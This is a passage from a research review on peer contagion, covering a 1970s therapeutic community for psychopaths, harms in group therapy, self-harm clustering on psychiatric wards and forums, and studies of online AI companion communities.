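In the 1960s and 1970s, a maximum-security hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario, ran a therapeutic community, a residential programme in which patients share responsibility for daily life and for treating one another. The offenders largely ran their own treatment. Science News' *Rehab for psychopaths* describes how the men made their own rules, set the punishments and confronted rule-breakers in sessions they led themselves. The programme was world famous, but according to the researchers Harris and Rice, who later worked at the hospital, nobody had evaluated it properly before it collapsed in 1978 in a power struggle between its clinical leaders and the nursing staff.

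In *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths* (1992), Rice, Harris and Cormier traced 176 men who had spent at least two years in the programme and followed their records for an average of more than ten years. They compared these men with untreated offenders, most of whom had gone to prison instead.

The researchers also divided the men by psychopathy, a set of traits that includes callousness, deceit and lack of remorse. Psychopathy is narrower than ASPD. Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002), in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*, report that up to 90% of offenders qualify for a diagnosis of ASPD but typically no more than 30% for psychopathy. They give these reoffending rates for the Canadian study:

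| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic men, any new offence | 87% | 90% |
| Psychopathic men, violent offence | 77% | 55% |
| Other men, any new offence | 44% | 58% |
| Other men, violent offence | 22% | 39% |

Treated psychopathic men were no more likely than untreated ones to reoffend, but they were much more likely to reoffend violently. Among the non-psychopathic men, those who were treated had lower rates of both reoffending and violent reoffending.

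Rice and colleagues chose the comparison men retrospectively and matched them on age, criminal history and the offence that brought them into custody. Men matched on all three can still differ in ways that affect later violence, such as mental illness, drug use or whether they have a family to go home to. The courts presumably also had reasons for sending some men to hospital and others to prison. Even with perfect matching, the study would have compared the programme with prison, not with a safer form of therapy.

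Still, poor matching does not easily explain the whole pattern. If the treated men had simply been more dangerous from the start, those without psychopathy should have done worse too, but they did better. Poor matching could explain both results only if the treated men with psychopathy were more dangerous than their matches and those without it were less dangerous than theirs. This is possible, but less plausible than a single bias.

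If the programme did make psychopathic men more violent, it might have done so in several ways. Skeem and colleagues explain that the men could neither refuse treatment nor drop out, and that professional staff provided little input or supervision. Patients had to spend up to two weeks naked in a sealed room with other patients, fed through tubes in the wall. Psychopathic men received LSD, alcohol and other drugs meant to break down their defences. They also went more often to a disciplinary programme or into seclusion, and men punished in these ways were more likely to reoffend. As of 2002, apparently nobody had tested whether the punishments explained the difference in violence.

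Peer contagion is another possible explanation, since the men spent years together with few staff to interrupt them. But contagion alone would not explain why the other men in the same groups became less violent. It would have to affect mainly psychopathic men, and McDowell and Caron's study of boys' conversations suggests the opposite, because the more deviant boys' talk followed their friends' approval less closely. A popular alternative is that psychopathic men learned from therapy how other people feel and used this knowledge to exploit them. The harm would then have come from what the treatment taught, even if the other patients never encouraged violence.

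Skeem and colleagues describe an English study that researchers have used to support this idea. Among male prisoners who scored high on traits such as superficial charm and manipulativeness, 86% of those who took short courses in anger management and social skills were reconvicted within two years, compared with 59% of those who did not. But the prisoners were not randomly assigned, and the same pattern appeared for educational and vocational training, where prisoners would have had less opportunity to learn how to exploit people. Some other difference between the men who took courses and those who did not may explain all of these results.

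A later Canadian programme, in Saskatoon, was also a therapeutic community but had more structure and professional supervision. It was meant to use patients' influence on each other for good. Psychopathic patients stayed an average of 104 days, compared with 242 days for patients without psychopathy. They also improved less, averaging 1.3 on a scale from 1 (no improvement) to 4 (substantial improvement), compared with 2.3 for the others. They did not appear to get worse, but the scale had no score for getting worse. The study also had no untreated group, so it cannot show whether supervision prevented the harm seen at Penetanguishene.

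Many clinicians took the Penetanguishene result to mean that therapy makes psychopaths more dangerous. Skeem and colleagues found little support for this in their study of 871 psychiatric patients in the community. Patients with psychopathic traits seemed as likely as others to become less violent if they received enough treatment. The treatment was ordinary outpatient care, much of it probably not in groups, so the finding is evidence against the idea that such patients are untreatable, but it does not show that group therapy is safe for them.

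### Patients' accounts of harm

Interviews can reveal events that the trials did not record. Lawson and Farquharson interviewed eight people who had received DBT and seven staff who had delivered it. All of them had experienced or witnessed negative effects, and most had responded to online advertisements, so the interviews show what can go wrong in DBT but cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

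The eight clients mainly complained about therapists and the programme. Several felt that staff treated reasonable objections, or even crying, as a symptom or as behaviour that interfered with therapy. Almost all said DBT had left them ashamed or with lower self-esteem, and one said, "I completely lost any self-esteem and confidence I had". They described rigid rules, a ban on discussing past trauma and an atmosphere like a primary school's. Afterwards, some stopped seeking help or avoided making friends.

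One client did say that DBT had made her self-harm worse. She had been told to wait 24 hours after harming herself before contacting the team, and she experienced this as a rejection. DBT therapists use this rule to avoid rewarding self-harm with extra attention, but in her case the feeling of rejection seems to have done harm.

Neither clients nor staff raised the influence of other group members enough for it to become one of the study's themes. This is mildly reassuring, since a full DBT programme includes a two-hour group every week and the interviewer asked about negative effects in general. But eight people could easily miss an uncommon problem. DBT groups are also run much like classes, with instruction and homework, so members may have had little chance to influence each other. And people do not always know where they picked up a habit. A patient who would remember a therapist humiliating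 her may not notice that she now talks about self-harm more because the group listens when she does.

Lawson and Farquharson also summarise an earlier study in which Barnicot and colleagues interviewed patients about either DBT or MBT. Lawson and Farquharson found no other earlier study in which researchers had asked patients directly about negative effects of DBT and given increased self-harm as an example. The DBT patients in this study, too, described hostile and critical therapists among their difficult experiences.

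MBT gives members more opportunity to hurt each other, because they discuss their own conflicts and question one another's accounts of them. Fonagy and colleagues write that many men find it harder to talk about their relationships in front of the group, and that the monthly individual session lets them discuss issues that came up in the group. Visintini and colleagues note that people with BPD may react impulsively to rejection. A critical remark from another member could therefore trigger self-harm in such a patient.

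If a group mocks or ignores a patient and she goes home and injures herself, the group has caused serious harm, but it has not modelled or rewarded self-harm, so the behaviour has not spread from one member to another. It would be contagion if she injured herself after hearing another member describe self-harm and seeing the others respond with sympathy and attention. The two problems call for nearly opposite responses. A patient whom the group has shut out needs more warmth from it, but if the group shows warmth mostly when someone describes self-harm, more of that warmth could make contagion worse.

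### Whether anyone has documented contagion

None of these trials or interview studies documents peer contagion in a therapy group for adults with personality disorders. The belief that it happens there is mostly an inference from learning theory, research on antisocial teenagers and clinicians' experience. The inference is reasonable, but researchers have hardly tested it.

Researchers could start with data that most group trials already collect. If members influence each other, patients in the same group should end up more alike than patients in different groups. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. At 0, knowing which group a patient attended would not help to predict her outcome, and at 1, everyone in a group would have the same outcome. Fonagy and colleagues assumed a value of 0.05 for patients who shared a clinician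 when they calculated how many men their trial needed. Visintini and colleagues' model allowed each patient to improve at a different rate but did not include which group the patient attended, so their analysis could not have detected whether patients in the same group had similar outcomes.

A high correlation between group members' outcomes would not be enough to show harmful contagion, because members also share a therapist and good influence makes people alike too. Researchers would also need to record who talked about self-harm in each session, how the others responded, and who harmed themselves in the following week. Even then, an event that upset the whole group, such as a therapist leaving, could look like contagion. Randomly assigning patients to groups with different proportions of members who were currently self-harming would address much of this, although an ethics committee might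 reasonably object to filling a group with the patients most at risk.

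## Observational studies of self-harm spreading on wards and in online forums

Patients on a psychiatric ward live together for weeks, so they have far more contact with each other than members of a weekly therapy group do. If self-harm spreads between patients, the spread should be easier to see there. Online self-harm forums also bring members into frequent contact, usually with no clinician present, which makes them the closest older parallel to AI companion communities.

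### Clusters on psychiatric wards

In an early study, *Self-mutilation and contagion*, Barent Walsh and Paul Rosen observed 25 young people for a year at a treatment centre for disturbed adolescents. Self-injury came in clusters that chance did not explain, which suggested to them that the adolescents were imitating each other. According to Counseling Today's *Responding to the rise in self-injury among youth* (2014), Walsh and Rosen defined contagion in two ways in 1985: as two or more members of a group injuring themselves within 24 hours, or as statistically significant bursts of self-injury in a group.

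The 24-hour definition can easily count coincidence as contagion. *Environmental changes to reduce self-harm on an adolescent inpatient psychiatric ward* (Reen, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) describes a 12-bed British ward that was about three-quarters full. The ward had about one incident every two days, excluding those involving two patients who self-harmed exceptionally often. If incidents happened at random at that rate, about 39% would come within 24 hours of the previous one. Some of these pairs would involve the same patient twice, but many would involve two patients who had not influenced each other.

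Statistical tests for clusters compare the actual timing of incidents with the timing expected if they occurred at random. One common method, the scan statistic, slides a window along the calendar or across a map and checks whether any period or area contains more incidents than chance would predict. *Quantitative Methods to Detect Suicide and Self-Harm Clusters*, a review of 79 statistical studies, reports that most of them confirmed clusters.

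But a real cluster doesn't show that patients influenced each other. On the ward Reen and colleagues studied, 62% of incidents happened between 5 pm and 11 pm, so incidents would cluster in the evenings even if no one imitated anyone. A cluster can also form when one patient self-harms several times in a bad week, or when a ward happens to admit three very unwell patients in the same month.

In *Patterns of contagion in self-mutilation epidemics* (1989), Rosen and Walsh later looked at who was involved in episodes as well as when they happened. They studied a treatment programme for adolescents using a sociogram, a diagram of the relationships within a group. Particular pairs were linked to the episodes, and a few individuals were at the centre of most of them. This is better evidence of influence than timing alone, because a tense evening or a staff shortage should affect the whole ward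 and not particular pairs. It isn't conclusive, since two friends might also be upset by the same quarrel.

Taiminen (1998), in *Contagion of Deliberate Self-Harm Among Adolescent Inpatients*, used similar methods over 12 months on a closed unit in Finland. Edwards, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *What do we know about the risks for young people*, report that the study covered 12 adolescents, whose motives included relieving anxiety and anger and feeling part of a group. Smith-Gowling (2018) quotes Taiminen's description of some of the self-harm as "an initiation rite that strengthened group cohesion". Belonging can evidently be a powerful reward on a closed ward, but these 12 patients may have been an unusual group.

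Other researchers found little sign that contagion was a problem. Cawthorpe and Somers, in *Behavioral Contagion Reconsidered*, analysed five years of records from a Canadian unit with 198 adolescent patients. Patients with no history of self-harm very rarely started, and those with a history tended to harm themselves less. Cawthorpe and Somers concluded that contagious self-harm did not appear to be a problem among patients with long stays. Edwards and colleagues also summarise a study by King and colleagues, which found no evidence of contagion among 57 adolescents on a short-stay American unit.

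These results conflict less than they seem to. Walsh and Rosen looked at when adolescents injured themselves, while Cawthorpe and Somers looked at whether patients started and whether self-harm became more or less common. An adolescent who already self-harms every week might do it on Tuesday instead of Friday because a friend did it that day, which would produce a cluster without adding any self-harm. But the overall decline in Canada could conceal some contagion if treatment reduced self-harm by more than the other patients increased it.

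Edwards and colleagues reviewed research on the risks of hospital care for young people, choosing which risks to examine with help from young people, a parent and staff. They searched 17 databases up to September 2013 and found only seven studies relevant to contagion. They described the evidence that contagion happens on young people's wards as mixed and had low confidence in it. They also noted that researchers had no fixed definition of contagion. They found no policy or guidance on the problem and no study that had tested a way to reduce it.

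The clearest accounts of bad influence came from two interview studies with 25 young people in total who had been in hospital with eating disorders. They described quickly copying each other, comparing themselves and competing to be thin. Some said they had become more ill or started to self-harm on the ward. These accounts support the idea that patients sometimes compete over who is most ill, for which there is little other evidence. But young inpatients in several studies also valued living with others who had similar difficulties, for the companionship and support. Edwards and colleagues had high confidence both that patients valued living together and that it had a bad side.

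### Patients who begin to self-harm after admission

Lesinskienė, Afrahi and Pociūtė (2024), in *Self-Injurious Behavior in Child and Adolescent Psychiatry Inpatient Units*, interviewed 30 staff from five units in Lithuania. The staff thought that most patients who self-harmed had the habit before admission, but some described patients who seemed to have learned it from others on the ward. Staff also said that patients occasionally harmed themselves together. Units placed patients with similar problems in different rooms so they would not encourage each other.

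Interviews like these show that staff believe self-harm can spread to new patients, but not how often it does. *Prevalence and clinical correlates of self-harm and suicidality during admission of children* reports that 64 of 105 children on one unit injured themselves at least once during their stay, but only three of the 64 had no known history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Some of the three may have had a history nobody knew about, and any who did start on the ward may not have learned it from anyone.

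Starting to self-harm on a ward therefore seems much less common than continuing. But a count of new cases cannot show whether the other 61 children injured themselves more often or more seriously because of each other. Such worsening is also the more likely harm for adults with BPD.

### Other reasons why incidents cluster

Distress, boredom and confinement can lead patients to self-harm without imitation. Kool and Jaspers (2022), in *Self-harm on a closed psychiatric ward*, studied 27 patients in The Hague, 20 of whom self-harmed. Tension or stress was the trigger mentioned most often, followed by reliving and interactions with staff. *Interventions to reduce self-harm on in-patient wards* also lists ward rules, limits on leave, loneliness and a lack of stimulation. Several of these affect many patients at once. If staff cancel everyone's leave, two patients might self-harm that evening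 for the same reason without either knowing about the other.

Canvin, Brierley-Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and contagion in acute psychiatric wards*, interviewed 17 British mental health professionals, including 13 nurses, about why violence, self-harm and other incidents seem to cluster. Most were confident that one incident caused the next. One psychiatrist said that if there were suddenly three in a day, "that's just not going to be chance". But a busy ward will often have three incidents in a day by chance. Baker, Kendal and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the link between service-user patient safety perceptions, incidents and subsequent contagion*, studied six adult wards in northern England, the busiest of which had 156 incidents with a recorded time in ten weeks. At that rate, over a third of days would have three or more incidents by chance alone.

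The professionals also described how one incident can cause another of a different kind. When a patient becomes violent, nurses rush to deal with it, and other patients lose the attention they were expecting. Afterwards the staff may gather in the office to check on each other, leaving frightened patients alone. Someone might then self-harm out of fear, or because it brings a nurse back. Canvin and colleagues compared these accounts with a strict definition of contagion, in which the same attribute must pass from one person to another and become more common overall. They found no evidence that safety incidents spread this way, although anxiety might.

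Baker and colleagues built an hour-by-hour record of each ward and found that an incident made another more likely for the next four hours. *Safety and Contagion in Inpatient Mental-Health Wards* (Bojke, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports a 49% increase in the odds. A 7% chance of an incident in a given hour, roughly the daytime average on these wards, would rise to about 10%.

The analysis compared each ward with itself, so permanent differences between wards cannot explain this. But a bad day could, if something kept patients on edge throughout it. The records also covered all safety incidents, not only self-harm, and the same patient might have been responsible for several in a row. Fear and absent nurses would also explain an effect that fades within hours at least as well as patients learning a habit from each other. The researchers also asked patients to rate the atmosphere. Patients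 most often attributed a stormy atmosphere to other patients and a calm one to staff, though one ward was an exception in each case.

Reen and colleagues tested a change aimed at the difficult evening hours. In June 2018 their ward added a regular nursing shift from 3 pm to 11 pm five days a week, and over the following months it introduced voluntary activities such as art, drama and therapy dog visits. Excluding the two patients who self-harmed most, the average share of patients who self-harmed in a month fell from 33% before the change, when it had been rising, to 20% afterward.

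The number of incidents, however, was already falling before the change and did not fall any faster afterwards. It rose if the researchers included the two patients they had left out. More staff and activities may therefore have kept some patients from self-harming at all without helping those who self-harmed most.

Fewer patients self-harmed when evening activities brought them together, which suggests that contact was not the main danger. This fits the finding that violence was rarer during structured activities in the American after-school programme. But Reen and colleagues had no comparison ward and could not separate the effect of the activities from that of the extra nurses.

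Carroll, Corcoran and colleagues (2016), in *Variation between hospitals in inpatient admission practices for self-harm patients*, asked whether admission itself might do harm. They followed 43,595 people who had gone to Irish hospitals after self-harming. Within a year, 21.6% of those admitted directly to a psychiatric bed returned after harming themselves again, compared with 14.1% of the others. Doctors are more likely to admit people at higher risk, so this difference alone is little evidence that admission does harm.

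To get around this, Carroll and colleagues used differences between hospitals, which admitted anywhere from 1% to 26% of such patients to psychiatric beds. Where people live largely determines which hospital they go to, so patients at hospitals with high and low admission rates should be otherwise similar. They estimated that admission raised the risk of returning by 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 20). But the two groups of hospitals had admission rates less than ten percentage points apart, so even small differences between their patients could distort the result. If admission does raise the risk, other patients' influence is only one possible reason. Others include the loss of ordinary routines and the difficulty of going home.

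### Online peer support for self-harm

In *Effectiveness, acceptability and potential harms of peer support for self-harm*, Abou Seif, Bastien and colleagues (2022) reviewed ten studies of support given outside clinics by people who have self-harmed. Eight studies were about online support, mostly on self-harm forums and message boards, and two were about groups that met in person. Most of the online studies involved people aged 16 to 25, and at least 80% of participants in every study were female.

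The reviewers judged the eight qualitative studies to be of high quality, so these are a good guide to what participants experienced. The two studies that also collected numerical data were weaker. None of the ten compared peer support with another treatment or with no support, so they are poor evidence of whether forums make people better or worse.

Members described substantial benefits. Many had felt ashamed or badly treated when they sought professional help, but on a forum they met people who understood and felt less alone. Some said the forum made them more motivated to recover or prompted them to seek professional help. In the face-to-face groups, members gained a sense of worth from supporting each other. A forum is also quick to reach, so someone with an urge to self-harm late at night might find another member who can talk them out of it.

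In the studies that asked, between 41% and 50% of members of online groups said they self-harmed less because of the group. In one of these studies (Murray and Fox, 2006), 46% reported no change and 10% reported an increase, so members who thought they had improved outnumbered those who thought they had got worse by about four to one.

That ratio may be too favourable. Members harmed by a forum might have left before the survey. People who self-harm also often improve over time anyway, as the adolescents in the large English trial did with or without group therapy. If those adolescents had been forum members, many would probably have credited the forum with their improvement.

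The risk that participants and researchers described most often was that forum content, such as a graphic image or a distressing story, would trigger self-harm. In Murray and Fox's study, 12 of 74 members (16%) said they used the forum intending to be triggered. These members felt competitive about self-harm when they read posts, and some regarded their own self-harm as "inadequate". Another study described the risk that members would have to post more extreme material to keep proving that they needed help.

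This resembles the competition that patients with eating disorders described on wards. It also shows how hard it is to separate selection from influence. Someone who visits a forum to be triggered already wants to self-harm and might have done it without the forum. But the posts could still make them more likely to go through with it, or make them feel they should do something more serious.

Forum members valued advice on hiding self-harm, which the reviewers list as both an advantage and a risk. It may spare someone an unwanted conversation at school, but it may also stop a parent from noticing that their child needs help. The reviewers also warn that forums could cut members off from people offline and discourage them from seeking professional care, though some members reported the opposite.

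Supporting others can also burden young members, who may feel overwhelmed by other people's stories and not know how to help. Members who ask for support may feel ignored or misunderstood. These harms can occur without self-harm spreading, so counting only self-harm would miss them.

### Moderation and other safeguards

Abou Seif and colleagues recommend that every forum have moderators, preferably including mental health professionals. Moderators can enforce rules against triggering posts. Any moderators who have self-harmed should be well into recovery and have support of their own. The reviewers also suggest trigger warnings, links to offline help, and asking patients about forums in clinical assessments. One study suggested that members of smaller forums were less likely to feel ignored.

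Participants and researchers suggested these precautions, which are sensible but don't come from tests of what works. The review excluded unmoderated forums, so it can't show how much worse they would be. It counted Instagram, Twitter and Reddit as moderated, although a volunteer who removes posts on Reddit does a very different job from a nurse on a ward. Members of forums with at least some moderation still described triggering and competition, so a moderator alone does not prevent them.

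When moderators delete a harmful post, other members are probably less likely to imitate it or reward it with sympathy. But the person who wrote it may feel rejected, as one DBT patient did when her team made her wait before contacting them. A moderator could avoid both problems by deleting the post and then writing to the person privately, but that takes much more time than only deleting it.

Some people may use peer forums because they cannot get the help they would prefer. The reviewers describe an Australian survey that asked 457 young people who had injured themselves what online help they would want in future. The most popular choice was instant messaging with a professional, ahead of peer support.

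### How forums differ from wards

| | Psychiatric ward | Self-harm forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | People whom clinicians admit, some against their will | People who choose to join |
| Who can leave | Patients who are detained need permission | Anyone, at any time |
| What members see | Each other's distress in person, and how staff respond | What others choose to post, and how members reply |
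| Who intervenes | Nurses, day and night | Moderators, if there are any, often after others have read the post |

A forum member can close an upsetting conversation, whereas a patient on a locked ward may have to listen to someone in distress through the wall. But discharge usually ends patients' daily contact with each other, while a forum member can stay for years. A post can also keep affecting new readers long after the person who wrote it has recovered.

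None of the ten studies in Abou Seif and colleagues' review can separate selection from influence, because they had no comparison group of similar people outside the forums. Selection is less of a problem on wards, where patients choose their friends but not who else is there. The greater difficulty on wards is that patients live through the same distressing events, which could lead several of them to self-harm even if none influenced the others.

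The strongest observational evidence of influence comes from schools, where pupils mostly don't choose their classmates. Alho, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Examination of self-harm clustering in adolescent peer networks*, used Finnish health records on more than 900,000 people born between 1985 and 2000. They identified pupils who had at least one schoolmate in the same year group with a recorded episode of self-harm by the end of ninth grade (about age 16). They then followed everyone without such a record of their own for a median of 11.6 years.

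In the first year, pupils with such a schoolmate had a 45% higher rate of self-harm than other pupils (confidence interval 25% to 69%). Over the whole period, their rate was only 5% higher (1% to 9%). Alho and colleagues adjusted for neighbourhood and for parents' income, education and mental health.

We would expect peer influence to cause an early rise that later fades. Lasting differences between families or areas should have kept the rate higher for longer. But a temporary problem that affected the whole year group, such as bullying, could produce the same pattern. The records also include only self-harm that health services knew about, so some pupils may have been quicker to get help after a schoolmate did.

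The effect is small in absolute terms. A 45% increase on the study's average rate of 165 people per 100,000 a year would add about 74 people. But many pupils in a year group barely know each other, so influence between close friends could be much stronger. Unlike in a school, most members of a self-harm forum have already self-harmed, and they talk about it often.

Pitman and colleagues ruled out selection in an experiment by asking every participant to imagine friends who self-harmed, but they studied urges to self-harm, not whether participants later harmed themselves.

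The Health Research Authority's *Self-harm contagion in psychiatric inpatients* describes a University of Oxford study that planned to use ward records to estimate how many further incidents each act of self-harm causes on average. That average would equal the share of all incidents caused by contagion, so an average of 0.2 would mean that contagion caused 20% of them. Researchers could try something similar with forums, since posts carry exact times, but they would also need to know what members did offline, because members can post about self-harm without having done it and many who do it never post.

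## Observational studies of AI companion communities

Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of posts from AI companion communities, but few have studied how members reply to each other. Most used the posts as a convenient source of descriptions of people's relationships with chatbots. The replies matter more for peer contagion, because a post alone doesn't show how other members responded to it. If someone writes that they have stopped seeing their friends, other members might congratulate them or urge them to phone a friend.

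### What the studies looked at

Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 250,000 posts for *Frictionless Love* to study the roles chatbots play in people's lives. Two other teams studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, Reddit's main forum for people with AI partners. It had about 27,000 members when Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed its most popular posts for *My Boyfriend is AI*, and more than 75,000 by the time of *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026). Lee's team also surveyed 43 people with companions and interviewed 13. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) measured how often members of companion forums write about their own chatbot. Of these researchers, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) focused most on how other people respond, in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*.

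| Study | Posts | How the researchers chose them | Replies between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 248,830 from seven forums | All posts up to October 2025, but only popular ones from the Character.AI forum | Not studied |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | 1,506 from one forum | Top-ranked posts, December 2024 to August 2025 | Not studied |
| Lee and colleagues | 2,464 from one forum, with 39,403 comments | Top-ranked and newest posts, plus others by the same users | Sorted by topic and tone, together with the posts |
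| Fabes | 5,504 from eight communities | Posts with words such as "attached" or "soulmate" | Not studied |
| Huang and colleagues | 5,370 from 11 forums, four of them about companions | The latest 500 or so in each forum | Read and quoted, but not counted |

Studies that leave out replies miss most of what members write. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) lists nine companion forums with a total of about 321,000 posts and 1.9 million comments, or about six comments per post. The main forum for Replika, a companion app, had nine comments per post.

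Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to search the posts they had collected for passages describing someone's exchange with a chatbot. It found 8,207, so at most about 3% of the posts contained one. The chatbot acted as a friend in 36% of these exchanges, a romantic partner in 31% and a coach in 13%. The researchers also used the model to label signs of addiction, including disruption to daily life. It labelled this disruption in 25% of exchanges with coach-like chatbots, compared with 17% of those with friend-like ones.

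These judgements rest on short passages and can make a light remark look serious. In the researchers' example, someone had sent their companion a picture of a burrito and was now blushing and "completely distracted at work". The model recorded a benefit, a harm and two signs of addiction. Human raters agreed with its judgements about addiction 80% of the time, but they were judging the same short passages. The study covers the effects people say chatbots have on them but has no data on how members affect each other.

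Much of what members post is not about relationships. Although Fabes searched for the language of attachment, only 45% of the posts he found were about the writer's own relationship with a chatbot. *Technically Love* (2026) sorted about 3,300 posts about AI romance by theme. Of these, 31% were about technical problems, 26% about the platforms' rules and moderation, 17% about effects on users, such as attachment or addiction, and 6% about love and closeness. Someone who spends two hours a day on a companion forum may therefore spend most of that time reading about software faults and company policy, and see much less harmful talk than one would expect from the hours.

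### Support

Pataranutaporn and colleagues used a language model to classify their 1,506 posts. Members offered help to others in 18.6% of the posts and sought validation (reassurance that their relationship was acceptable) in 28.5%. New members often described relief at finding people like themselves. One had felt alone for years and wanted to hear that falling in love with a chatbot did not make them a bad person.

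A second language model classified the same posts, and the two models agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough. They are also percentages of posts rather than members, and one enthusiastic member can write dozens of posts.

Much of the help is practical. When a company changes the model behind a chatbot, the companion's personality can change too, and experienced members write guides to restoring the old one. In Lee and colleagues' survey, people reported using more techniques for shaping their companion's behaviour after joining a community that shared such techniques. This is some of the most direct evidence that members change what other members do, but it is self-reported and based on only 43 responses. The survey received 502, and the researchers removed the rest as spam or poor-quality answers.

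The same respondents did not think the community mattered very much. They ranked online communities fourth of five influences on their relationship, below themselves, the companion and the company that ran it, and above only their family and friends.

Talking to other users can also bring in perspectives that a private conversation with a chatbot lacks, according to *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), an interview study of people in intimate relationships with chatbots. One interviewee made friends online who were also dating chatbots, and helped them. The researchers think such contact can interrupt a retreat into the relationship, the opposite of what peer contagion would predict. But they infer this from interviewees' accounts, and people who had retreated completely would be unlikely to volunteer for an interview.

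Whether help is beneficial depends on what it helps people do. A guide to restoring a lost AI companion might comfort someone who is grieving, but it might also draw back someone who had just decided to stop using one.

### Correction

Members do caution each other. Huang and colleagues quote someone who sympathised with a heavy user, called the habit an addiction, and mentioned a forum they had created for people with the same problem. Another objected to using Character.AI to cope with trauma, saying it was meant for role-play and entertainment. Some members mixed reassurance with warning. One told people who felt embarrassed about having a companion that society was at fault, but added that it was easy to get attached or use the chatbot as an escape.

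Such replies show that correction happens, but Huang and colleagues did not count them, so we cannot tell how often a worrying post receives one. Seven of their 11 forums were about mental health, religion, spirituality or the future of technology. Many of the sternest warnings they quote are about religious guidance and probably came from people with no attachment to a chatbot. Unlike these people, a member of a companion forum might lose friends by criticising chatbots.

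Some of the pressure to cut down comes from users themselves. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who tried to quit Character.AI, returned within days or weeks, and asked others on Reddit for help. In 40 posts (12.6%), they had started to realise that the app was affecting their lives more than they had intended. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) collected Reddit users' accounts of trying to stop. Deleting the app worked for some and failed for others, but 18 of the 19 entries about taking up other activities described them as helpful. People who found nothing helpful may have been less inclined to write about it. Still, recovery could spread through a forum where members exchange such advice, just as dependence might spread through another.

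On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, only 1.9% of the top-ranked posts warned others about risks, or about one for every 15 that sought validation. These figures may undercount warnings, since members would probably put most of them in replies, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues did not analyse. Under the forum's rules, members are also supposed to report a problem to the moderators instead of confronting the person, so some correction may happen out of public view. Because Reddit ranks posts partly by members' votes, an unpopular warning would also have been less likely to enter the sample.

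### Approval of dependence and withdrawal

Pataranutaporn and colleagues reported that 9.5% of the posts described emotional dependence on a companion and 4.3% described avoiding real relationships. One member compared choosing a chatbot over a man to choosing filet mignon over an old hot dog. Another had applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access to a companion. A third wrote that they had felt panic at the thought of losing their companion and didn't care if people called this dependency.

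The researchers describe a "feedback loop" in which members' mutual validation turns private shame into shared pride. This resembles reinforcement, with warmth as the reward. Feeling less ashamed of an odd but harmless attachment may leave someone better off and make it easier for them to see friends. The worry is that members also approve when someone stops seeing friends. Without the replies, we cannot tell how much of their approval is for this.

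Reddit post scores, which are based on members' votes, could help answer this. Researchers could check whether posts about giving up friends score higher than posts by the same people about seeing friends. They could then check whether members whose posts about withdrawal scored well wrote more about it afterwards, as the matching principle would predict. Agarwal and colleagues collected these scores but used them mainly to choose which Character.AI posts to include.

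Writers mentioned no harm in 71% of posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, and 25.4% of posts described a clear overall benefit, compared with 3.0% that described overall harm. These figures may understate harm, because a member who posts a picture of their companion has no reason to mention a problem such as poor sleep. The forum also welcomes positive stories, and people who had bad experiences may have left. The finding that 72.1% of users were single may also be too high, because it includes posts whose writers did not mention a partner.

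About 26 posts (1.7%) mentioned suicidal thoughts. One member relied on their companion to keep them from suicide and self-harm, because they had attempted suicide after the last people they confided in abandoned them. They wondered whether they had come to the forum for "the echo chamber". How other members replied to such a post matters most. They might have praised the companion for keeping the person alive, encouraged the person to find a doctor they could trust, or done both.

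### Shared beliefs about what the chatbot is

Some users come to believe that their chatbot is conscious or has a spiritual message for them. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses online "spiral" communities, whose members share a sense that a digital awakening is under way. These communities have their own vocabulary, symbols and posting style, and their members appear to validate each other more and more. The researchers do not equate this with psychosis or consider it a single phenomenon.

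If members do increasingly confirm each other's beliefs, that would be fairly pure peer influence. But people who already held such beliefs would also seek each other out and then use the same words and symbols. Nobody has followed newcomers to see whether their beliefs grew stronger after they joined. It is also unclear how many members are harmed. One might enjoy the idea of a digital awakening much as other people enjoy astrology, while another might stop sleeping because of it.

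r/MyBoyfriendIsAI bans discussion of whether AI is conscious, because the moderators think it derails the forum. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees described "two camps" among people with companions: those who see only a machine that reflects what the user puts in, and those who suspect there is a little more to it. People in the second camp who raise the idea on Reddit are often told that they are mentally ill, and the two camps have drifted apart.

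The ban probably keeps many members from seeing claims that could unsettle them, but it may also send people who already believe those claims to places where nobody disagrees. A moderator would see fewer such posts and could reasonably conclude that the rule had worked, even if the people who used to write them had become more convinced elsewhere.

### Hostility from outsiders

People with AI companions receive a lot of abuse. Participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) described harassment and death threats. One knew a woman on her Discord server who received harassing letters at home after her personal details were published online. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI also report insults. One responded to a message questioning their sanity by making a picture to celebrate their AI marriage. Some newcomers discovered the forum through posts elsewhere that mocked it.

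Ridicule also affects people who never post. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes a participant who watched videos mocking people who turn to AI for emotional support and read comments claiming that nobody loved these people. She felt ashamed and began to question whether what she was doing was okay. Another participant thought the worst part of having an AI partner was being unable to tell anyone.

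Ridicule may persuade some people to give up a companion that was bad for them. But it also makes users less likely to mention the companion to a friend, who might have noticed a problem and raised it kindly. The community may then be the only place where they can talk about it. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI similarly argue that bullying isolated people only isolates them further.

Lee and colleagues found their interviewees tended to prefer private or invitation-only groups because they expected more trolling on public ones. A closed group protects its members from strangers, and a smaller one may give each person more attention, as one study of self-harm forums suggested. But closed groups also shut out friendly sceptics. Suppose 30 of 100 people on a public forum think a member should see her friends more often. If 40 members move to a private server and only four of the sceptics go with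 them, the sceptics' share falls from 30% to 10%. A member who moved would hear much more agreement, even though nobody had changed their mind.

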